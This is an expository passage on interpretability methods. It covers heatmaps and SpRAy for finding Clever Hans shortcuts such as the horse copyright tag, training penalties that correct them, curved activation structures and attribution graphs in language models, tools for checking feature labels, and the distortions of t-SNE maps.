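The third kind of visual work uses pictures to discover something about an existing model. In a well-known case, heatmaps revealed that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on the photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the case and a method for finding others like it. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

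### Good scores for a bad reason

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 images with 20 classes of object. The classifier, which was not a neural network, condensed the patterns in small patches of an image into a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector. A linear model then turned the list into a score for each class. The list had separate entries for the whole image and for seven parts of it, including each quarter.

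The researchers compared the Fisher-vector classifier with a neural network by average precision, which is 100% if every photograph with a horse gets a higher "horse" score than every photograph without one. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.5% for horses, and the neural network scored 81.6%. Their averages across all 20 classes were 60.0% and 72.1%. Horses were therefore one of the classes where the Fisher-vector classifier seemed nearly as good as the neural network.

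About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left, because they came from one online collection of horse pictures. The tag appeared in both the training and test photographs, so a classifier that relied on it scored better on the test. The separate entries for each quarter of the image probably made the tag easy to learn.

### From a score to a heatmap

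The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the pixels. It has a conservation rule, which says that the shares must add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for image $x$ and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. As the score passes back through the layers, each unit's relevance goes to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

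$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer.

Suppose a tiny network gives "horse" a score of 3, with 2 from unit A and 1 from unit B. If the left pixel contributed 3 to A and the right pixel contributed 1, the left pixel gets 1.5 of A's 2 points of relevance and the right pixel gets 0.5. If they contributed 1 and 3 to B, they get 0.25 and 0.75 of B's 1 point. The left pixel's total is 1.75 and the right pixel's is 1.25, which add up to the original score of 3.

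Conservation alone doesn't make a heatmap correct, since assigning the whole score to one random pixel would also conserve it. The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps were also coarse, because the software couldn't trace a patch's relevance to particular pixels and instead spread it evenly over the patch.

### From heatmaps to groups

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups:

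1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every test photograph of a horse.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it.
4. Judge from the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links how many groups there are, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at examples from each group.

The fourth step uses two tables. $W$ has a 1 for every pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. $D$ has each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software calculates the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, which are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Lv=\lambda v$ has a nonzero solution $v$. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups of heatmaps.

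For example, if heatmap 1 is linked only to 2, and 3 only to 4, then

$$L=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joined heatmaps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

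For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers identified four groups:

- In one, the heatmaps marked the horse and its rider.
- In another, they marked the tag in portrait-format photographs.
- A third group marked the tag in landscape-format photographs.
- The fourth marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

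The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the photographs. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps of a classifier that relies on it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also analysed the other 19 classes and ranked all 20 by the second eigenvalue, which is small when a class splits into distinct groups. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the horse class ranked first, so a developer who had never noticed the tag would have known to check that class first. They also plotted the groups with t-SNE, a projection that places similar heatmaps close together. t-SNE can distort distances, but they used it only for illustration.

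### The algorithm, the person and the test

Lapuschkin and colleagues overstate what SpRAy does when they write that it summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The software compared grids of numbers and could not identify the tag. It put the tag in two groups, presumably because photographs of different shapes have the tag in different places after shrinking. A person had to recognise that the marked corners contained text, that both groups had the same cause, and that a copyright notice has nothing to do with horses.

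The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. These edits are better evidence than any heatmap because they don't depend on LRP being right, although the researchers show them only for example images.

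The horse case is also weaker evidence for grouping than it seems, because SpRAy found a fault the researchers already knew about. They had found the tag in 2016 by looking at individual heatmaps.

A better example is a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software filled the empty strips along the edges of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted these strips at the top and bottom. In photographs of planes in flight, the strips were usually plain blue.

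The researchers tested this by filling the strips in other ways. In aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, while sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the fault was less serious than the horse classifier's.

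### Could numbers or words have found the tag?

The two models' accuracy differed most on birds, dogs and sheep, and hardly at all on horses, so comparing accuracy by class would have directed attention to the wrong classes.

Error rates for smaller groups of photographs are more useful. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared recall (the share of horse photographs a model recognises) for photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier's recall was considerably higher with the tag, while the neural network's was about the same. This comparison would have exposed the fault without a heatmap, but only if someone had thought to sort the photographs by tag. If the collection had recorded which website each picture came from, a routine comparison of recall by website might have exposed it too.

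Error rates can also suggest the wrong cause. Both models recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles, so both seemed to rely on hurdles. The heatmaps supported this for the Fisher-vector classifier, but for the neural network they highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Many photographs with hurdles showed a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view may have been easier for the neural network to classify. Editing out the hurdles, as the researchers did with the tag, would be a more direct test.

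Another option is to calculate a number from the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance of pixels outside the box around an object by the average inside it. If the average is 0.3 outside and 0.2 inside, the ratio is 1.5, and the background counts more per pixel than the object. The ratio was especially high for boats, which the Fisher-vector classifier recognised by the water. A high ratio can indicate a possible problem without anyone looking at a picture, but it doesn't identify what in the background matters.

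Generated descriptions might fill that gap. A language model that can read images could describe every horse photograph, and a program could check which phrases are more common for the photographs the classifier gets right. If "copyright notice in the corner" were one of them, the flaw would be clear. But a description of a horse show might easily leave out a small tag, so it would help to give the language model only the region the heatmaps mark. The search would then still rely on the attributions, and the descriptions would replace the last step, in which a person looks at the group.

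Nobody noticed the tag for almost a decade, but people may not have been looking for such faults. The delay therefore doesn't prove Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that studying a model only from its behaviour doesn't work. A test on horse photographs from another source would probably have revealed that something was wrong, though not what.

### Training a model to ignore the tag

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, correct such faults by adding a penalty during training. A person marks the parts of each image that should not matter, and the software penalises the network if its output is sensitive to them. Without the class weights and a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the quantity to minimise is

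$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

The first part penalises wrong answers. $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The second part penalises wrong reasons. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked location $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $h_{nd}$ is the value at that location, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A pixel of the tag with a gradient of 3 adds $9\lambda$, but only $\lambda$ if training reduces the gradient to 1. Pixels on the horse add nothing because they are not marked as irrelevant.

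The researchers tried this on five classes from PASCAL VOC 2007, with a neural network that had also learned to use the tag. After the correction, its heatmaps no longer marked the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs of horses had tags too, so part of the drop may just come from losing an unfair advantage, though the figures don't show how much.

A test on pictures of clothing avoids this problem. In the training images, the shade of a small patch in one corner indicated the correct label, but in the test images the shade was random. Without correction, accuracy was 97% in training and 48% in the test. With the penalty, test accuracy was 85%. Adding copies of the training images with the patch randomised and the label unchanged worked equally well. The corrections came from a simulated user who never made mistakes.

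Schramowski and colleagues also used grouped heatmaps on a scientific problem. Their network distinguished healthy from infected sugar-beet leaves with 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. The heatmaps showed that the network identified infected leaves by the gel they lay on, which had a different reflectance from the gel under healthy leaves. A biologist marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant. After the network was retrained, the heatmaps highlighted the leaf, often the diseased spots, and accuracy was 95%.

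Clean heatmaps are weak evidence of success here, because the penalty acts directly on the gradients used to compute them. The researchers therefore also replaced the background in the test images with an average colour. With one average, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one; with another, it was 50% and 82%. The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, where the researchers couldn't get the network to ignore the background completely.

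For this method, someone has to spend time marking the images and has to know which parts are irrelevant. A copyright tag is easy to rule out, but an unexpected clue in research is harder to judge because it might be a discovery. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) takes the other approach, correcting classifiers with generated examples.

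### Thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts. If a tag affects a fifth of the images, someone who looks at ten random heatmaps has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 10%, and looking at 100 heatmaps raises it only to 63%.

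Grouping means that a person has to check only a few heatmaps per group, but it can miss small groups. SpRAy also compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best for clues that stay in the same place from picture to picture. No heatmap can mark a shortcut that has no location, such as darkness or blur. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such faults, reports that medical classifiers can rely on hospital identifiers and on properties of the scanner. A heatmap could mark a printed identifier, much as it marked the horse tag, but not a scanner's effect on overall contrast.

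Other tools give the user more control over the grouping. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive display of grouped explanations that runs inside data scientists' programming notebooks. The evaluation suggests that the display encourages people to come up with more ideas about a model, though those ideas are useful only if people test them.

People may also fail to recognise a shortcut when an explanation marks it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a user study with models trained on deliberately flawed data, in which only some of the practitioners were told what flaws to expect. It concludes that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut if the user already knows about it, but that the methods tested could not conclusively detect unknown ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes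 a way to score explanation methods on this task and is more optimistic about some of them. The people who found the tag and the blue strips did discover unknown shortcuts from heatmaps, but they were experts in the method and were looking for faults.

A newer approach searches inside the model instead of comparing heatmaps. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the concepts that a vision transformer, a common type of image network, has learned and how strongly they influence one another. For a given class, the software finds the concept that most affects the score, then measures how often other concepts are active along with it in images of that class. The paper reports that this method found suspicious links for freight cars and hummingbirds without human labels. A concept needn't have a fixed place in the image, so the method could in principle find shortcuts that SpRAy would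 miss. But if it linked freight cars to railway tracks, someone would still have to decide whether that was a fault. Tracks are usually good evidence of a freight car, but a model that relies on them could fail to recognize one on a ship.

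## Pictures of computation inside language models

Researchers look for concepts inside language models, as they do inside image networks. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of thousands of activations that changes from layer to layer. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers plot them and look for shapes. If a shape suggests a step in the computation and an experiment confirms it, researchers have a new account of how the model works.

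### Days of the week on a circle

The clearest shapes come from arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers start again at zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed how a small network had learned to do this addition from examples. It placed the numbers around circles, so that adding a number meant turning by an angle.

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models also place the days of the week around a circle. If Monday is at 0°, each later day is about 51.4° (360/7) further round. Adding two days to Monday is a turn of two steps to 102.9°, where Wednesday is. Saturday is at 257.1°, and two more steps lead to 360°, which is Monday again, so a model that adds this way needs no special rule for the end of the week.

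Networks store coordinates, not angles, but they can still add angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

To choose an answer, a network can score each day by the cosine of the angle between that day and the result. For Monday plus two days, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and Saturday and Sunday −0.90.

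With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network uses several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Both groups also changed the activations to check that the circles mattered. Nanda and colleagues' network did worse when they removed the frequencies that its circles used, but not when they removed others. When Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on the circle, the language models' answers changed. Researchers can also find such patterns by calculation. Nanda and colleagues relied heavily on the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in a list of numbers.

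### A curve for counting characters

Many emails and old documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a language model has to work out whether the next word fits, though its tokens don't include their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Researchers at Anthropic wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each position from 1 to 150 characters into a line, they averaged a language model's activations in an early layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a projection that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. The 150 averages form a corkscrew-shaped curve when plotted along the first three directions.

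As with the arch in Anscombe's quartet, the points didn't lie on a straight line, even though a straight line fit them well. A linear formula could predict the character count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, and a reader given only that number would have expected a simpler shape. Gurnee and colleagues had started with linear formulas and made little progress.

The curve makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width. If the model stored each as a single number, its attention heads, which compare tokens and move information between them, could only multiply the two. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would give 2,250, and a count of 60 on an 80-character line would give 4,800. The second product is larger, although the second line has 20 characters left and the first has only 5.

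When counts and widths lie on a curve, a head can compare their directions instead. Suppose each character adds a turn of 2°, so that a width of 50 is at 100° and a count of 45 is at 90°. A head that turned every count by a further 10° would line the two up, and the cosine of the angle between them would be 1. The cosine would be 0.87 for a count of 30 and 0.34 for a count of 10. The best match would occur with five characters left, whatever the width of the line.

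Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the real curve. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads, each with a different offset. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

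Before drawing the plot, the researchers had used software to split the activations into internal features, which are learned patterns like those in Grad-CAM's feature maps. Ten features responded to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of one continuous curve, so the researchers drew it. The curve gave them a simpler explanation than the ten features had. After finding one attention head that rotated the curve, they correctly predicted that there would be others.

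### Could the projection have made the shape?

The main objection to such pictures is that a striking shape may come from the way the researchers drew it. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose eight points around a circle should each have a similarity of 0.5 with their two neighbours and zero with all the others. This is possible in eight dimensions. In the best five-dimensional approximation, the similarities are:

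| Steps apart | Intended similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 |

The similarity now falls below zero and rises again, which makes the circle look rippled on a plot. Gurnee and colleagues use a larger version of this calculation to argue that the model packs 150 counts into a few dimensions, and that ripples are the best way to do it. But their PCA also reduces the number of dimensions, so it could add ripples that aren't in the model.

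Researchers can check whether a pattern is just a product of the plot by looking for it without the plot. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 detectors, one for each count, directly on the activations. Each detector responded most strongly to its own count, less to nearby counts, and slightly more again to counts further away. This result shows that the ripples are not just a product of the plot, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the curve.

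To test that, the researchers removed the curve's directions from the activations. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

They also moved the model along the curve. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters out of 50, and the continuation " aluminum." needed ten, so the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers changed the activations $a$ to

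$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

where $\mu_{42}$ is the average activation for a count of 42 and $\mu_c$ is the average for another count, $c$. Making this change in just six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A third test changed only the text. Some of the heads that find the start of a line also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length, it drew those heads' attention away from the start of the line and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that diverted more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

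These tests are good evidence that the model uses the count and that the activations' position on the curve matters. The evidence that heads turn the curve comes from the model's weights. When the researchers applied one head's weights to the curves for count and width, the curves lined up with a small offset, but a random head from the same layer didn't line them up.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models. The curve was smooth in models that predicted line breaks well, such as Gemma 2 9B (77.9% right), and much less regular in the four sizes of GPT-2 (12.3% to 19.7% right). This fits the idea that the curve helps models count.

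However, T-Tech measured only correlations, without altering any activations. In three of the better models, the curve made one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the experiment. The models might have adapted to that width, or the match might come from PCA, which tends to produce slow waves that span whatever range of data it is given. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would help distinguish the two explanations.

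### How researchers make an attribution graph

A curve is a natural way to show a quantity such as a character count, but most answers depend on many different pieces of information. An attribution graph is a diagram of how these pieces combined to produce one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers replace the neurons with a larger set of internal features. Few of these are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable concept.
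2. Correct the replacement for the prompt. The software adds error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copies the original's attention patterns.
3. Draw the nodes. These are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the error terms and the possible next tokens.
4. Calculate the links. Each link's weight is the direct effect of one node on another.
5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and links that have little influence on the answer.
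6. Group similar nodes by hand and name the groups.

The first step introduces errors. Before correction, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original for only about half the test prompts. The second step makes the outputs match exactly, but the replacement may still compute them differently from the original.

In the fourth step, the weight of a link from source $s$ to target $t$ is

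$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" is 1.5, the link has a weight of 3. The links into a feature add up to its total input.

To prune the graph, the software ignores the signs of the link weights and rescales them so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path to the answer. If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 0.9 of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.54. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the answer.

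The person drawing the graph has to decide how much influence to keep. Ameisen and colleagues give the results of four choices for the same prompt. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27-node graph is the easiest to read, but it leaves out far more of the computation than the 236-node graph. Published diagrams are usually simpler still, because the researchers merge nodes into groups and leave out parts they consider uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

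### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

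The graph suggests that the model took both steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote saying the name of a capital. Both groups lead to features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside these steps.

The researchers grouped and named the features, then tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

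The California test is the most convincing because it changes the supposed middle step and produces the answer the explanation predicts. Some other effects are less informative because the method holds altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees certain results in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

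This finding can be stated in a sentence, without a diagram. A visual display is more useful during the search, when even a pruned graph may have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The researchers used an interactive display to follow the paths and look up what each feature responded to. The public program *circuit-tracer* lets others make and test such graphs on models that already have a trained replacement model.

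Pictures contributed more in Ameisen and colleagues' study of addition. For each feature, they drew a 100-by-100 grid of every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and marked the sums that activated it. A diagonal stripe means that the feature responds to a particular total, and regularly spaced dots mean that it responds to particular final digits in the two numbers being added. The grid fully describes when the feature is active for these sums.

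The researchers concluded from these grids and the graph for 36 + 59 that the model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit separately, then combines the two to get 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The two separate calculations are well supported, but the exact arithmetic within them is less certain.

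The graphs also copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. In one example, the prompt gives the N of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the model completes the rest. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

The choice of replacement also affects the shape of the graph. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 links long with the researchers' preferred replacement and 3.7 with a simpler type. The preferred type can combine several similar steps in different layers into one. This makes the graph easier to read but can hide steps in the original model's computation.

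Experiments can measure how much these choices matter. Researchers removed one feature from the original model and measured the effect on another. Across many pairs of features, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore safer to trust than long ones that no one has tested directly.

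Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas graph shows what the method can find, but a graph for a new prompt will probably be less clear.

### Labels written by language models

To read an attribution graph, a person has to know what each internal feature responds to. With millions of features, researchers often use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label such as "references to missing items". Another language model can then score the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

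A label is quicker to read than a page of highlighted passages, and people can search thousands of labels for a word. But labels can miss patterns that don't depend on what the words mean. T-Tech found features that respond to a token's position in the line, including one in Llama 3.1 8B that is most active about 62 characters in. Its activation forms a hill when plotted against position. The automatic labels for such features were often plausible but missed their role in tracking position.

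Human readers had similar trouble. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. They saw the differences only when they tested the features on text with known line widths. A graph of activation against position can show the pattern at a glance, but someone first has to think of plotting position.

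### Finding the labels that fail

A language model that checks another model's labels may make the same mistakes. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a visual system that brings people back into the process. They tested it on 16,384 internal features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each labelled every feature, and each label had three automatic scores.

*DECODE* divides the work into three stages. The user first compares pairs of similar features to find concepts that the software has split arbitrarily. Next, the user judges whether each feature's label fits the passages that activate it, in which words are shaded by how strongly they activate the feature. Finally, for each label that doesn't fit, the user decides whether the label misses a pattern in the passages or the passages have no pattern. A classifier trained on these judgements then assesses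 the remaining features.

Three researchers with experience in interpretability each used the system for about two hours. They made between 138 and 168 judgements each, and the classifier did the rest:

| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label missed a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
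| Label missed a topic or other context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

According to all three, most failures came from features that had no coherent pattern, so rewriting the labels wouldn't help. The side-by-side display also revealed that one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had a feature of its own. Nobody could have seen this fault from one feature's label, even an accurate one.

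To measure the quality of the judgements, one of the system's designers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, classified the 233 features that at least one expert had fully classified by hand. The automatic scores alone gave an average F1 of 0.36 across the five categories. The individual experts' final results were hardly better, at 0.37 to 0.41. The judgements the experts made themselves scored 0.60 to 0.65, but those the classifier made for them scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

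The experts' clearest advantage was in recognising features with no coherent pattern. They and their classifiers identified 67% to 87% of these features, compared with 10% using the automatic scores, under which 58% were rated as well explained. People looking at the passages could apparently tell when a label described a nonexistent pattern.

The totals in the table are much less reliable, because each expert fully classified only about 100 of the 16,384 features by hand. Kim and colleagues point out that the 233 test features were unusually hard for the classifier, since the system selects ambiguous cases for people to judge. Combining all three experts' classifications raised the score to 0.62, but mainly because human answers replaced the classifier's on the test features, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the other 16,000 or so.

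As with the AutoML tools, nobody compared *DECODE* with a plain table of the same information, though one expert who had done similar work in spreadsheets said the tool would have been more convenient. The order of the information may also matter, since the expert who read the labels before the passages later had to correct three judgements. The other two read the passages first and didn't have this problem.

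### Adding text to circuit diagrams

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a website meant to make these methods accessible to non-specialists. ELIA displays three analyses of the language model OLMo 2: a heatmap of how the words in a prompt influenced the output, a projection that compares the prompt with known types of task, and a circuit diagram similar to an attribution graph. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, uses each picture and some of the data behind it to write an explanation, much as a language model did for SHAP charts.

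Eighteen computer-science undergraduates used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Those with the least experience with language models got 95% right, the intermediate group 98% and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system, with its generated text, helped less experienced users catch up.

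Their experiment can't show this, because every student saw the text. The questions may have been easy, since nearly everyone answered nearly all of them correctly. With only 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced users. To find out what the text contributed, the researchers would need harder questions and a second group that saw only the diagrams.

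Many of the students found the main circuit diagram overwhelming, and they often asked the person running the session for context. They preferred a smaller diagram that let them explore one part of the circuit at a time. They also praised the three-dimensional projection as very clear, though an inexperienced viewer cannot tell whether its clusters are really separate.

Eidt and Feldhus also checked the generated text against the data. For the circuit pages, 297 of 308 claims (about 96%) passed. A program compared numbers and feature names directly, but Qwen2.5-VL itself checked the more general claims, under fixed rules. One claim, that the early layers identify the basic elements of the text, passed with the recorded reason that this is a well-established general principle. The same claim could have passed for almost any prompt, whatever its circuit diagram showed.

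## Drawing many-dimensional data to build a cancer classifier

The Wisconsin breast cancer data, a standard test for classifiers, describe 683 tissue samples, of which 444 are benign and 239 malignant. Each sample has scores from 1 to 10 for nine features, such as how uniform the cells are in size. If there were only two features, a doctor could plot the samples, see where the malignant ones lie and draw a boundary around them. Her drawing would be the model, an example of the fourth kind of visual work, building an interpretable model by visual means. But nobody can plot nine features on a flat page in the same way.

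A projection could still show each sample as a point on a map, but this loses information, according to Boris Kovalerchuk, who co-wrote the chapter that defines the four kinds. He draws each sample as a line instead.

### What a t-SNE map can hide

t-SNE and a similar method called UMAP make many of the point maps in scientific papers. For each sample $i$, t-SNE converts the distances to all the other samples into probabilities:

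$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between samples $i$ and $j$, so close neighbours get high probabilities. The software chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each sample, so that all samples have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves points on a flat map until the probabilities calculated from the map match the original ones as closely as it can.

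Because of these separate scales, the size of a cluster on the map shows little about how spread out its samples are in the original data. Suppose two groups of 100 samples each are far apart, and one is ten times as spread out as the other. The wider group's samples get scales ten times as large, so the probabilities within the two groups are about the same, and the map shows two clusters of similar size.

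The gaps between clusters can mislead too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE can produce the same map from strongly separated clusters and from clusters with hardly any separation. This is possible because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out.

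For example, suppose four samples form two clearly separate pairs, with a distance of 1 within each pair and 3 between samples from different pairs. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44, so all four samples are almost equally far apart. Yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same set of maps from either dataset.

Bergam and colleagues did the same with real data on 2,638 cells. They made an "impostor" dataset whose clusters were barely separate, and its t-SNE map looked essentially like the original's. The impostor kept the distances in the same order from smallest to largest, so the map still correctly showed which cells were nearest to which.

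A doctor may care most about unusual samples, which t-SNE is particularly bad at showing. A sample's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so even an extreme outlier gets a full set of neighbours. Bergam and colleagues prove that no t-SNE map can show one point extremely far from the rest. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster.

They could also destroy two real clusters by adding one sample at the average of the whole dataset. In data with many features, the samples may be almost equally far from one another. The distance from each sample to the average is then only about 0.71 times the distance between samples, so the added sample becomes the nearest neighbour of every other sample.

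These are constructed cases, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE does display clusters that are compact and well separated. A map is therefore a reasonable source of ideas about which groups might exist, but a poor way to confirm them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often used projections both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. They used simpler projections such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, so warnings about t-SNE address only part of the problem.

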